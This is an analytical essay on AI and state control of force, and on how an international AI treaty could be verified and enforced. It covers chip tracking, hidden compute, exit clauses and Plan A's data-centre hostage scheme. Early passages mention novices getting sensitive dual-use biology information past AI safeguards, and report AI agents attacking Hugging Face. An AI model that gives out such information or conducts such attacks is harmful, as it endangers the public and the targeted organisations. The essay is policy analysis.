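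AI helps beginners much more with tasks that require no hands-on work. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. The models often did even better on their own. About 90% of the participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

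Knowledge therefore seems to be spreading faster than practical skill. Automated laboratories could narrow the gap by doing the work that the novices in Boston found hard. Better-prepared users could narrow it too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. A trial with biology graduates and the models of late 2026 would measure the present danger better than another trial with novices.

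### Drones in the hands of militias and cartels

Cheap drones have already enabled some armed groups to attack from the air. In 2017 General Raymond Thomas, then head of American special operations, said that on one day Islamic State had flown about 70 drones against Iraqi forces, and the Iraqi offensive had nearly come to a halt. Many of the group's drones were commercial models that dropped grenades. Mexico's defence ministry counted five attacks with explosive-carrying drones in 2020 and 260 in the first eight months of 2023, as cartels fought one another and the army.

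The Houthi movement in Yemen has gone furthest in using missiles and drones. From late 2023 it attacked more than 100 merchant ships with them in and around the Red Sea, which led many shipping companies to take the much longer route around Africa. Western navies shot down most of the drones, but often with missiles that cost many times as much as their targets.

These groups succeeded with cheap hardware and without advanced AI. AI could make that hardware much more effective. A drone that finds its own way to a target needs no radio link for defenders to jam, and software could let one person direct dozens of drones, so small groups would need fewer trained operators.

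But drones have mostly strengthened organisations that were already strong. The Houthis ruled much of Yemen and received weapons from Iran. The cartels had money, recruits and territory before they bought their first drone. Islamic State had drones but still lost Mosul in July 2017 to a larger army with foreign air support. From these cases, drones seem more likely to make it harder for governments to retake areas they have lost than to let a few individuals defeat a capable state.

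### Whether attackers or defenders gain as both spend more

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that in several kinds of conflict, extra investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. A small army can't guard a long border, so an invader can find a gap, but if both armies keep growing, the defender can eventually cover the whole line. Debates about the offence-defence balance often overlook this shift and treat the balance as a fixed property of a weapon.

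Software flaws follow a similar pattern. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have the same chance, p, of finding any given one. The attacker needs one flaw that the defender has missed. For each flaw the chance of that is p(1 − p), so the chance that the attacker has at least one is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰. This is about 9% when p is 1%, 61% when p is 10%, and 94% when p is 50%. Beyond that point, more searching by both sides helps the defender. The attacker's chance falls back to 61% when p is 90%, and to about 9% when p is 99%.

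This gives some reason for hope, since AI makes searching very easy for both sides, but it also suggests that things could get worse before they get better. The result depends on both sides searching equally hard and on the defender repairing everything it finds. A large software company can come close to meeting these conditions, but the owner of an old hospital scanner that no longer receives updates can't, however good AI becomes. Biology may not follow the pattern at all, since there is no short list of dangerous organisms for defenders to work through.

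Defenders do have a head start, because the leading companies can give their newest models to software makers and security teams before an open model catches up. AISI describes this lag as a window to prepare. It lasts four to seven months, which is long enough to patch a browser but short for a water company that replaces its control systems once every twenty years.

People who run open platforms think defenders gain from open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, The Next Web reports. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that fast. The two men probably have different victims in mind. Hugging Face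 has engineers who can set up a new defence overnight, while most hospitals would have to buy one. To use the window well, a government would pay for repairs at the places least able to make their own.

Police can also use AI. Investigations often produce more messages, payments and video than officers can examine, and AI can search all of it. People who plan a physical attack usually have to buy things, travel and talk to one another, which leaves traces that AI might find. AI helps police least against someone who works alone and needs only a computer. The same tools would also let a government watch everyone.

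### Earlier alarms about lost control

Governments have previously feared that a new technology would make small groups uncontrollable. Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867, and some anarchists soon celebrated it as the weapon that would make a poor man equal to an army. Between 1881 and 1901, revolutionaries and anarchists killed a Russian tsar, a French president, an Austrian empress, an Italian king and an American president. Only the tsar died from a bomb. The bombers did not bring down any government, and police forces in different countries began to share information about suspects.

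In the 1970s Theodore Taylor, who had designed American nuclear weapons, warned that terrorists might build a crude atomic bomb from stolen material. Much of the basic physics was already public, but no group is known to have built such a bomb since, mainly because states have guarded the uranium and plutonium fairly well.

Choussat compares AI to encryption, which is a closer case because it is software anyone can copy. While the United States still restricted encryption exports, officials feared police would no longer be able to listen in on criminals. Criminals did adopt encryption, but in 2020 French and Dutch police got into EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with drug traffickers. By June 2023, investigators had gone through about 115 million conversations, and police had arrested more than 6,500 people.

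States kept control in these cases for different reasons, and not all of them apply to AI. A cyberattack requires no rare metal that states could guard, although suppliers of synthetic DNA and laboratory equipment can still check their customers. Police could break into EncroChat because its users all relied on one company's network, but someone running an open model on a private computer doesn't need a network. Still, the people who raised the earlier alarms wrongly assumed that attackers would make full use of a new technology while governments carried on as before, and that error would be easy to repeat.

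### What a loss of control would look like in the data

A strong sign that states were losing their monopoly on force would be armed groups taking lasting control of places that governments had once ruled. More crime, or even a terrible attack, would not be enough by itself to show this. The International Committee of the Red Cross has estimated in recent years that about 200 million people live in areas that armed groups control or contest. Most of them are in countries where the state was weak long before modern AI, so a moderate rise in that number would prove little. A similar loss of control in countries with well-paid police and working courts would be much harder to explain without some new source of power for small groups.

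Researchers could also track how many people it takes to do a given amount of harm. The attacks of 11 September 2001 took 19 hijackers and a larger organisation behind them. If groups of two or three repeatedly caused damage that used to take dozens of people, AI or some other technology would be replacing the helpers who might have talked to the police. Tracking the share of serious attacks that police solve would also be useful, because deterrence depends on attackers expecting to be caught.

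If a state is losing its ability to keep order, spending may change before violence rises. People who no longer trust the state to protect them hire guards, pay gangs to leave them alone or move away. Insurers raise their prices or refuse to cover certain risks. Each of these also happens for ordinary reasons, so a pattern across them is better evidence than any one figure. If open models were the cause, the changes should appear within a year or so of a major release, and in many countries at once, since anyone can download the model on the same day.

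This kind of evidence suits frequent harms such as cyberattacks and drone strikes, where the numbers build up and governments have time to react. It is poorly suited to attacks with engineered diseases, which would be rare, so the statistics would look normal until one happened. Governments would have to rely instead on laboratory trials and on how people with some training fare when they try harmless versions of the same work.

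## Could cheating on a treaty be detected?

Inspectors would have to catch violations of an AI treaty before anyone was hurt, so they would look for the chips, people and new research that a forbidden project needs. Chips are the easiest of these to find, and most verification plans start with them.

### Why chips are the usual target

Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) points out that a handful of companies design the most advanced AI chips and fewer than 20 factories make them. Rodriguez and Cox report Daniel Kokotajlo's view that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare. The biggest sites use as much electricity as a power station produces, which makes them hard to hide.

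Scher and Thiergart would follow each AI chip from the factory and treat the search for secret data centres as a backup, because these are hard to find. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and only a small fraction house AI chips. Satellite photographs show a building and its power lines, but not what kind of computers are inside. Developers are also learning to train one model across several sites, so a secret project might not need a large building.

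A cheater might also try to train a model without AI chips. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. No government could use that many in secret. The largest successful training run on scattered machines has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and those machines had AI chips.

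Scher and Thiergart assume the cheater is a government willing to spend billions of dollars. They want checks that make cheating far more expensive, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long, but they don't expect any check to make cheating impossible.

### Finding and guarding the chips

Each country would first declare its data centres and the AI chips in them, and owners would report every sale or move. Inspectors would then visit, choose chips at random and compare their identification numbers with the list. Scher and Thiergart think both measures could be ready within a year. Tracing the millions of AI chips already in use is harder, because no central register of them exists. New chips are easier to follow, since inspectors can count them as they leave the factory.

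After the count, inspectors have to make sure that the chips stay where they are. Both countries would monitor cameras and guarded gates to see whether anybody was carrying chips out. At the end of the Cold War, American and Soviet inspectors similarly watched the gates of each other's missile plants. At a later stage, servers around the world could locate the chips by sending them signals and working out the distance from the delay in their replies. Engineers would first have to make the chips' digital identities very hard to forge.

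The main drawback of these early steps is political, because foreign inspectors would enter some of the most valuable buildings in the country. Scher and Thiergart stress that access can often replace technology. A government that lets inspectors in and shows them its code needs little new equipment. If it wants to reveal less, it has to wait years for devices that let inspectors check compliance without exposing its secrets.

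### What the declared chips are doing

A declared chip can still do forbidden work. Training a model and running one both consist of basic arithmetic, so inspectors can't easily tell from outside which one a chip is doing. Scher and Thiergart describe several ways to find out.

The quickest way to make cheating detectable is to divide the chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. A group can answer users' questions on its own, because only text has to go in and out. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange far more data than the slow connections could carry. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code. But the limits on connection speed might also block permitted services that handle images or video, and better methods of training across separate sites could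 make these limits useless.

In another method, inspectors watch an approved job and record its pattern of power use and network traffic, then compare the site's later readings with that record. They ask to see the code again only if the pattern changes. Operators could also keep a detailed log of each training run, so that inspectors could repeat small parts of the run and check whether the results match. They would have to do this in a data centre that both governments trust not to leak the model, and none exists yet.

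Engineers could also put a small secure processor next to each AI chip to monitor or restrict what the chip does. The processor would sit inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Engineers could fit these devices to existing chips, but each government would have to convince itself that the other had not built in a hidden flaw.

| Layer | Measure | Time until ready | Main cost or weakness |
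|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Register of owners and locations | Under 1 year | Millions of older chips to trace |
| Chip accounting | Chips that report their location | 2 to 4 years | Needs hardware that resists forgery |
| Site inspection | Counting and identifying chips | Under 1 year | Foreign inspectors on site |
| Site inspection | Joint watch on gates and perimeters | Under 2 years | Permanent foreign monitoring |
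| Use of declared chips | Slow connections between groups | Under 1 year | Hampers some permitted uses |
| Use of declared chips | Power and network patterns | Under 2 years | Inspectors see code for a time |
| Use of declared chips | Repeating parts of declared jobs | 1 to 5 years | Needs a data centre both sides trust |
| Use of declared chips | Secure monitoring processors | 2 to 5 years | New hardware beside or inside chips |
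| National intelligence | Satellite images | Under 1 year | Can't tell AI sites from others |

Scher and Thiergart estimated the times in the table. They rate the repeated jobs and the monitoring processors as moderately feasible and everything else as highly feasible. The equipment looks affordable, since Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware for Plan A would cost single-digit billions of dollars.

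An operator would combine these methods to account for its chips' time and show that too little was left over for a forbidden run. Under the MIRI draft, this accounting would have to be precise. The largest run the draft would allow, 10²⁴ operations, takes about 278,000 hours on one H100, by its figures. A site with 10,000 H100s has 240,000 such hours every day. If 1% of those hours went unexplained, they would add up to a run of that size in about four months. The accounts will also never balance exactly, because chips often repeat calculations for innocent reasons.

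### Checking research

The MIRI draft's other main restriction is a ban on research that makes AI more capable. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher, who led the work on the draft, lists 28 measures that could help governments enforce such a ban. He does not try to settle which research to ban.

Much of this research leaves almost no physical trace. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing power than eight H100s provide. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. Under the MIRI draft, nobody would look for them, because anyone could keep up to sixteen H100s without monitoring.

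An idea that works in a small experiment often fails in a large one, and some of the most important methods show their full value only at scale. Researchers who wanted to advance the frontier would so need bigger clusters, which are easier to notice. Inspectors could also examine the code of any training run on monitored chips and ask where an unfamiliar method came from. That would stop a secret group from testing its ideas on the world's largest machines, though the group could still use those ideas on its own machines.

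Known AI companies are easier to watch. Full-time auditors could work inside them, as American nuclear regulators have done at power plants since 1978. An AI system could read all of a company's code and alert inspectors only when something looked forbidden, but both governments would have to trust that system and know that it had been given all the code. Companies could also register their research plans in advance, or have several employees certify that no banned work was going on. Certificates are cheap and easy to introduce, but a company capable of cheating would submit false ones.

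Scher estimates that a credible ban would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, because most people and investors obey the law. He calls the figure speculative. It also concerns human researchers, and AI systems may soon do most of the research. Companies can copy those systems at will, and violators could hide them more easily than a team of scientists. Governments could reduce this danger by keeping research-capable models away from unmonitored chips, but that would require much better security than AI companies have now.

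The most serious drawback of these checks is the threat to freedom, since a government could use them against political opponents or legitimate science. Whistleblower programmes carry little of this risk, and Scher considers them among the most useful measures he found.

### Interviews, whistleblowers and spies

A secret project needs people who keep quiet, at least while humans still do much of the work. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter for frontier AI, few enough that inspectors could interview many of them and notice when well-known experts disappeared from public view. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit.

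Governments can also reward people who report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families. Informants in an authoritarian state would still risk prison or worse, so the programme would probably work better in the United States than in China. That could make a treaty less attractive to Washington, because American violations would be exposed first.

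Spies can follow up informants' reports by intercepting messages, tracing payments for chips and recruiting people inside a project. Arms control treaties since the 1970s have accepted such spying and forbidden each side to obstruct the other's satellites. None of this requires new technology, and Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be the best way to find secret projects.

Once a government suspects cheating, inspectors have to search the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and the host has no right to refuse. No government has ever dared to use this power, so it does little to deter cheating. An AI treaty might do better to make surprise inspections routine.

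### The chips nobody finds

The AI Futures Project estimates that under Plan A the two governments could find 98.5% of existing AI chips, mostly by looking for large sites and following chip companies' sales records, according to Astral Codex Ten. Its forecasters test the plan against the worst case, in which China hides the remaining chips and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. They calculate that this project would still need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave China a decisive advantage.

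Chip smuggling gives some idea of whether 98.5% is realistic. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. That was about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. The estimate is rough, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, partly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of all smuggling is detected.

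Three percent is twice the 1.5% that the AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could miss, and sales records are least useful for tracing smuggled chips. But many of these chips probably run in ordinary commercial data centres, which China would have to declare and American inspectors could visit for the first time. The world's stock of chips is also growing quickly, and in the Plan A scenario it reaches about 200 million H100-equivalents by early 2029. The chips smuggled by the end of 2025 would make up only a third of one percent of that stock, although smugglers will have moved more by then. The estimate of 98.5% is therefore plausible for a treaty that both governments enforce well.

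The forecasters are optimistic mainly because a secret project would have far less computing power than the open ones, and Plan A tries to make progress depend mostly on computing power. The project would also have to stay hidden for years while lie detectors and monitoring equipment improved. The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that a secret project would both escape detection and progress fast enough to win, and concludes that cheating would not be worth it.

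China would benefit from an American slowdown just by signing the deal, whether or not it cheated. A commenter on the group's blog overlooks this in objecting that China could gain from cheating even if its secret project failed, because the deal would slow America down. A secret project adds a small chance of winning and a much larger chance of getting caught, which could end the slowdown. Cheating makes the most sense for a government that expects the deal to collapse anyway, or that suspects the other side of cheating too.

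### How long a hidden project would need

Whether a secret project would need a decade to catch up depends on how fast AI methods improve. If a country hides 1.5% of the world's chips, the declared stock is about 66 times as large (98.5 ÷ 1.5). Suppose the treaty freezes the declared projects, and the secret project closes that gap through better methods alone. If those methods let it do six times as much with the same chips each year, it matches the computing power behind the old frontier in about 2.3 years. If methods improve only 1.5-fold a year, it takes about 10 years.

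| Share of chips hidden | Sixfold improvement a year | Threefold | 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.9 years | 3.2 years | 8.6 years |
| 1.5% | 2.3 years | 3.8 years | 10.3 years |
| 0.15% | 3.6 years | 5.9 years | 16.0 years |

Ho and colleagues' main estimate of recent progress is sixfold a year, while the MIRI treaty proposal uses threefold. At the sixfold rate, finding nine-tenths of the hidden chips would delay the secret project by only 1.3 years. Slowing progress to 1.5-fold a year would delay it by eight years. Finding more chips widens the gap once, but new methods narrow whatever gap is left every year.

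Limits on research are the hardest part of a treaty. They matter most to how long the treaty could safely last, but inspectors have the least reliable means of checking them because ideas can't be counted the way chips can.

The calculation probably makes the secret project look too fast, because it assumes that the project learns of every improvement, that new methods help a small project as much as a large one, and that the project's chips last. If heavily used chips fail after about five years, as one critic of Plan A suggests, a ten-year project would need a secret supply of new ones. Even after matching the old frontier, the project would still have to go beyond it to build a superintelligence.

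The calculation also makes the secret project look too slow because it compares the project's chips with the entire declared stock, when a single training run needs only a small part of that stock. At the speeds in the MIRI draft, half a million H100s could complete 10²⁶ operations in less than three days. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer operations than that. A secret project with the right methods could train a model as good as many of today's within days. But it would lack the computing power to run the huge number of experiments and the millions of AI researchers that an intelligence explosion might require.

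The AI Futures Project's scenario fits the slow end of the table. In one branch, China hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the declared projects use around 100 million for research. Algorithmic progress would close that 200-fold gap in 13 years at 1.5-fold a year, but in only three years at sixfold. The forecasters' own model is more detailed, but this comparison suggests that their forecast of a decade depends heavily on Plan A's success in slowing new algorithms.

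### What earlier inspectors missed

Uranium and plutonium leave traces that nuclear inspectors can detect. In 1992, samples from North Korea showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. Chip inspectors would lack this advantage, because a stolen AI chip gives off nothing unusual and looks much like any other computer part.

Even with that advantage, inspectors have done much better at checking declared sites than at finding secret ones. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities but missed a large secret weapons programme. Many countries later agreed to give inspectors wider access. In 2002, an exiled opposition group publicly revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz.

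The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a country can cheat on a large scale when a treaty has no inspectors. The convention took effect in 1975 and banned the development and stockpiling of germ weapons, but it set up no system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists argued for years about whether to believe it.

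Other governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. The breach had lasted about seventeen years, even though American officials had suspected it for much of that time. (What governments can do once they are sure is a separate problem.)

An AI treaty with inspectors at every large data centre would be much stronger than the Biological Weapons Convention. But the research it banned would resemble Soviet bioweapons research more than nuclear engineering, because small teams can do much of it in ordinary buildings and the same skills have peaceful uses. Although the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, any of whom might have talked, it took well over a decade for one senior insider to reach the West.

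Scher notes that a secret AI project needs both experts and chips as long as people do most of the research, but only chips once AI can do it. The project could then be much smaller, with few employees who could defect or tell an interviewer the truth. A treaty would therefore be easier to verify if governments signed it before AI took over most AI research.

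## Could a major power be stopped from leaving a treaty?

Even perfect inspectors can only report treaty violations, and other governments then have to decide how to respond. A state might not need to cheat, because most arms control treaties let members leave after a few months' notice, and major powers have done so several times.

### What exit clauses allow

Article X of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended it a day before it took effect. In 2003 it announced that it was leaving, citing American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, and the UN Security Council responded with sanctions. North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons, though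 many governments still refuse to recognise the withdrawal and regard it as a member in breach.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found similar clauses in most of the treaties he reviewed as models for an AI agreement. The record of exits looks like this:

| Treaty and year agreed | Notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
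| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 3 months | North Korea announced its exit in 2003; no other member has left |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | 6 months | The United States left in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | 3 months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023; the treaty expired in 2026 |
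| Paris Agreement on climate, 2015 | 1 year | The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026 |

The American exits from the two missile treaties show that a major power can lawfully leave a treaty and face few consequences. In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, which he said hindered its defence against terrorists and rogue states. President Vladimir Putin called this a mistake, but in May 2002, before the exit took effect, he signed a new treaty with Bush on reducing warheads. The United States left the INF Treaty after years of accusing Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned. In 2025, Russia announced that it would no longer observe the treaty's limits either.

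New START ended without either country withdrawing. The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. When the extension expired in February 2026, they had no replacement.

Negotiators could omit the exit clause. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a member of a treaty without one can usually leave only if all the others consent, or if the parties evidently meant to allow it. A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving, but only if nobody foresaw it and it radically transforms what the treaty requires. Finke thinks this exception might apply if a country outside an AI treaty suddenly had a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

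In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which guarantees free speech and fair trials and has no exit clause. The UN replied that North Korea could not leave unless every other member agreed, so it is still formally a member.

A major power has even less to fear from the law. The Security Council can impose sanctions, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply.

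Finke expects that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, unless members could physically shut down each other's AI projects. A reputation for keeping promises is valuable to a country that needs allies and trading partners, but much less so to one that expects a breakout to make it strong enough to do without them.

Finke would still include an exit clause with four months' notice as long as some outsider has a realistic chance of building frontier AI. His proposed agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out when it was safe to relax the limits. If the parties couldn't agree on the organisation's conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A fixed end date is easy to check, but companies that expected the limits to lapse would spend the final months preparing to race.

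### Why a promise can lose its value

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would spare them both the damage of war. One of his answers is that a state may expect its rival to grow stronger and then demand better terms. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power can make a settlement impossible even when both sides know all the facts.

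Suppose two states are in dispute over something worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of it. While they are equally strong, each can expect 40 from fighting. If one will soon have a 90% chance of winning, the other could then expect only 8 from a war and might have to settle for that. The weakening state does better to fight now unless it can trust its rival to keep offering at least 40. The rival can promise this today, but will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger. If the rival's chance of winning rose only to 55%, the other state could still expect 36 from a later war, and a modest payment today would make up the difference.

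Fearon also pointed out that some concessions weaken the state that makes them, such as giving up territory it needs for defence. A country that leads in AI makes this kind of concession when it stops developing it. The first country to start again might then gain so much power that nobody could hold it to any agreement it had signed. This makes the commitment problem worse for an AI treaty than for one on fishing or trade.

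### When staying is worth more than leaving

A simple condition shows what a treaty's designers have to work with. Let S be the value a government puts on staying in the treaty, W the value of a successful breakout, L the value of a failed one, and p the chance of success. The government stays if

S > pW + (1 − p)L

or, rearranged, if p is less than (S − L) ÷ (W − L).

Suppose that lasting dominance with a well-controlled AI is worth 100 to a government, and that death or permanent defeat is worth 0. It values life under the treaty at 60. A failed breakout would return everyone to an ordinary race, which it values at 40. It leaves if it thinks its chance of success is above 20 ÷ 60, or one in three. Changing one term at a time gives these results:

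| What changes | S | W | L | Leaves if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 100 | 40 | 33% |
| Sanctions or limited strikes after a failed breakout | 60 | 100 | 20 | 50% |
| Loss of most of its computing after a failed breakout | 60 | 100 | 10 | 56% |
| A larger share of AI's benefits for members | 80 | 100 | 40 | 67% |
| 10% risk that the winner's own AI kills everyone | 60 | 90 | 40 | 40% |
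| More than 40% risk of the same | 60 | below 60 | 40 | Never |
| 30% risk that a rival breaks out first and wins | 42 | 100 | 40 | 3% |

The numbers are only illustrative, but the last row shows how quickly fear of a rival leaving can end a treaty. A government that trusts its rival will leave only if it has at least a one-in-three chance of success. If it thinks the rival has a 30% chance of successfully leaving first, staying is worth only 70% of 60, and almost any chance of success is enough. Good inspections lower p and reassure each government about the other.

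*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* mainly argues that a treaty would need no punishment if every leader believed that breaking it and building superintelligence meant death. The article is from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It notes that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons, because nobody wins a nuclear war. The article accepts that a reckless government might gamble on superintelligence if it saw a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but holds that the real odds are nothing like that.

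In the example, the argument works only if leaders are very pessimistic. They would pass up a breakout that was sure to succeed only if they put the risk above 40%. At 10%, a common figure among researchers, they would still leave if they had a 40% chance of success. Leaders also change, so a president who considers superintelligence suicidal may sign the treaty, and the next one may think the danger is exaggerated.

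A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A asked what would happen if both governments secretly knew how to build superintelligence with very few chips. Each could then run a superintelligence without the other noticing. The deal would hold only if both were so afraid of losing control that they refused to run one even while suspecting that the other might. A deal in which each can see what the other is doing requires much less fear to keep.

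### Sanctions and force against leavers

The MIRI draft lets a country withdraw, but only after giving twelve months' notice and proving during that time that it won't be able to build dangerous AI afterwards. It must destroy its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or place them in custody approved by the treaty's council. After it leaves, it can still face sanctions, sabotage or military strikes if it seems to be building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties.

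A country that wants to race gains nothing by leaving on these terms, because it would have to give up the chips it needs. It would do better to keep the chips and risk the other countries' response. The clause is more useful as advance notice of what that response would be.

That response could work against most countries. MIRI's governance team notes that chips wear out and become obsolete, so a state that could no longer buy them would slowly lose its AI industry. Even the United States depends on factories in Taiwan to make its best chips and on one Dutch company for the machines that print them. If the United States left the treaty and Taiwan and the Netherlands stayed, they could in theory cut off its supply. But it is hard to imagine either doing so while it relies on American protection.

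If the United States or China left, the other would have to lead the enforcement. The council decides by consensus, so the accused country could probably block a finding against itself. The draft also lets a single member act on its own evidence, so China could lawfully bomb an American data centre, at the risk of nuclear war. The departing country may not believe a threat that is so dangerous to carry out, in which case the threat would not lower L.

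MIRI's team offers North Korea and Iran as examples of what other countries can do. Sanctions made North Korea poorer but did not make it give up its nuclear weapons. Iran never left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other countries repeatedly sabotaged its nuclear programme before Israel and the United States bombed it in June 2025. Force can therefore set back a weaker state that doesn't yet have nuclear weapons, but neither case is a good guide to stopping a country with hundreds of warheads.

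The team also worries that the loyal members might drop the treaty and join the race if they learned of a breakout and were not certain they could stop it. The country that left first would then escape punishment and keep its head start. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that their draft does not include, such as switches that would let each government permanently shut off the other's chips. The AI Futures Project built Plan A around a version of this idea.

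### Data centres as hostages

The project calls its version mutually assured compute destruction. Under Plan A, the United States would build nearly all its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and the chips in them would stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from China. China would build in Canada and depend on messages from the United States. If either broke the deal, the other could cut off the messages and destroy the buildings without attacking its rival's homeland. Each country would also keep a reserve of chips that the other could not threaten, roughly equal to what it had before the deal.

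In the condition above, this lowers both p and L, because the leaver loses the machines it needs to win and much of its economy. It also gives each government a terrible weapon against the other. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the blogger 1a3orn criticises the lack of rules for settling disputes, and this weapon makes that lack much more dangerous. A quarrel over one research method could destroy the most valuable part of both economies, and 1a3orn asks whether the plan is to hold a Cuban Missile Crisis at regular intervals.

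One Plan A author argued that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present situation. That may be right once a deal exists, but a government deciding whether to sign would want to know what kind of dispute could lead to the loss of its data centres.

In the comments, 1a3orn added that it would be hard to tell when somebody had broken the deal. Radar can detect missiles in the air, and each nuclear power knows that the other has it, but the sign of an intelligence explosion might be a panel of experts who disagree. Deterrence by sabotage has the same weakness, as Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers. Plan A's open research and monitored chips would at least let outsiders see much more than they can today. One reader of Forethought's critique thinks good enough verification would solve most of the scheme's problems.

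Verification would not stop a government from using the threat for other purposes. China might decide that its economy relied less on AI than America's did, and that destroying both countries' data centres would leave it ahead. Or it might threaten to do so during a dispute over Taiwan. Chinese leaders might worry about an erratic American president who could ruin their economy without firing a missile at China. An agreed dispute procedure would help, because any threat made outside it would clearly breach the deal.

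Forethought doubts that the victim of a breach would carry out its threat to destroy the other side's data centres. Plan A depends on this threat, but fear of retaliation could stop either side from acting on it, just as it stops each side from attacking in nuclear deterrence. The victim would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, since the country that left could otherwise rebuild very quickly. By then, that could mean destroying most of the physical economy in both countries.

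China would have a further reason to hesitate. In Plan A's 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's AI computing power and China has 20%. But the protected reserves are split according to each country's share before the deal, which was 80% for the United States and 8% for China. If both countries lost everything except their reserves, China would fall from more than half of America's computing power to a tenth. A Chinese leader who had just caught the Americans cheating might prefer to keep the data centres and race.

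Enforcement would also have to be fast, because a country that broke the deal could secretly disable the shutdown switches and send troops to guard its data centres. Forethought suggests keeping each country's forces out of the region where its data centres stand. A third power would make enforcement harder. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within China's reach and the rest within America's, neither China nor America could stop Europe alone. Each would have to trust the other to do its share, and Europe and China might break the deal together.

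The AI Futures Project's appendix on how its Plan A could fail includes a scenario in which a leader decides it is time to pull ahead and dares other countries to stop him. In several of the failures, the monitoring works but the people in charge find reasons to dismiss the warning.

### What happens if the deal collapses late

Forethought calls the chips that accumulate under the deal "dry tinder". Plan A holds back new algorithms from about 2030 but lets computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so the explosion would be about 25 times faster with the computing power of 2033 and about 600 times faster with that of 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033,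 and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

A commenter on Forethought's essay objected that some steps take a fixed amount of time. If an experiment takes a week, extra chips won't make it shorter. Compressing a year into a day would require avoiding nearly every such delay at once. The objection makes the 600-fold figure hard to believe, but even a tenfold speed-up would turn a year into five weeks, leaving two governments very little time to negotiate.

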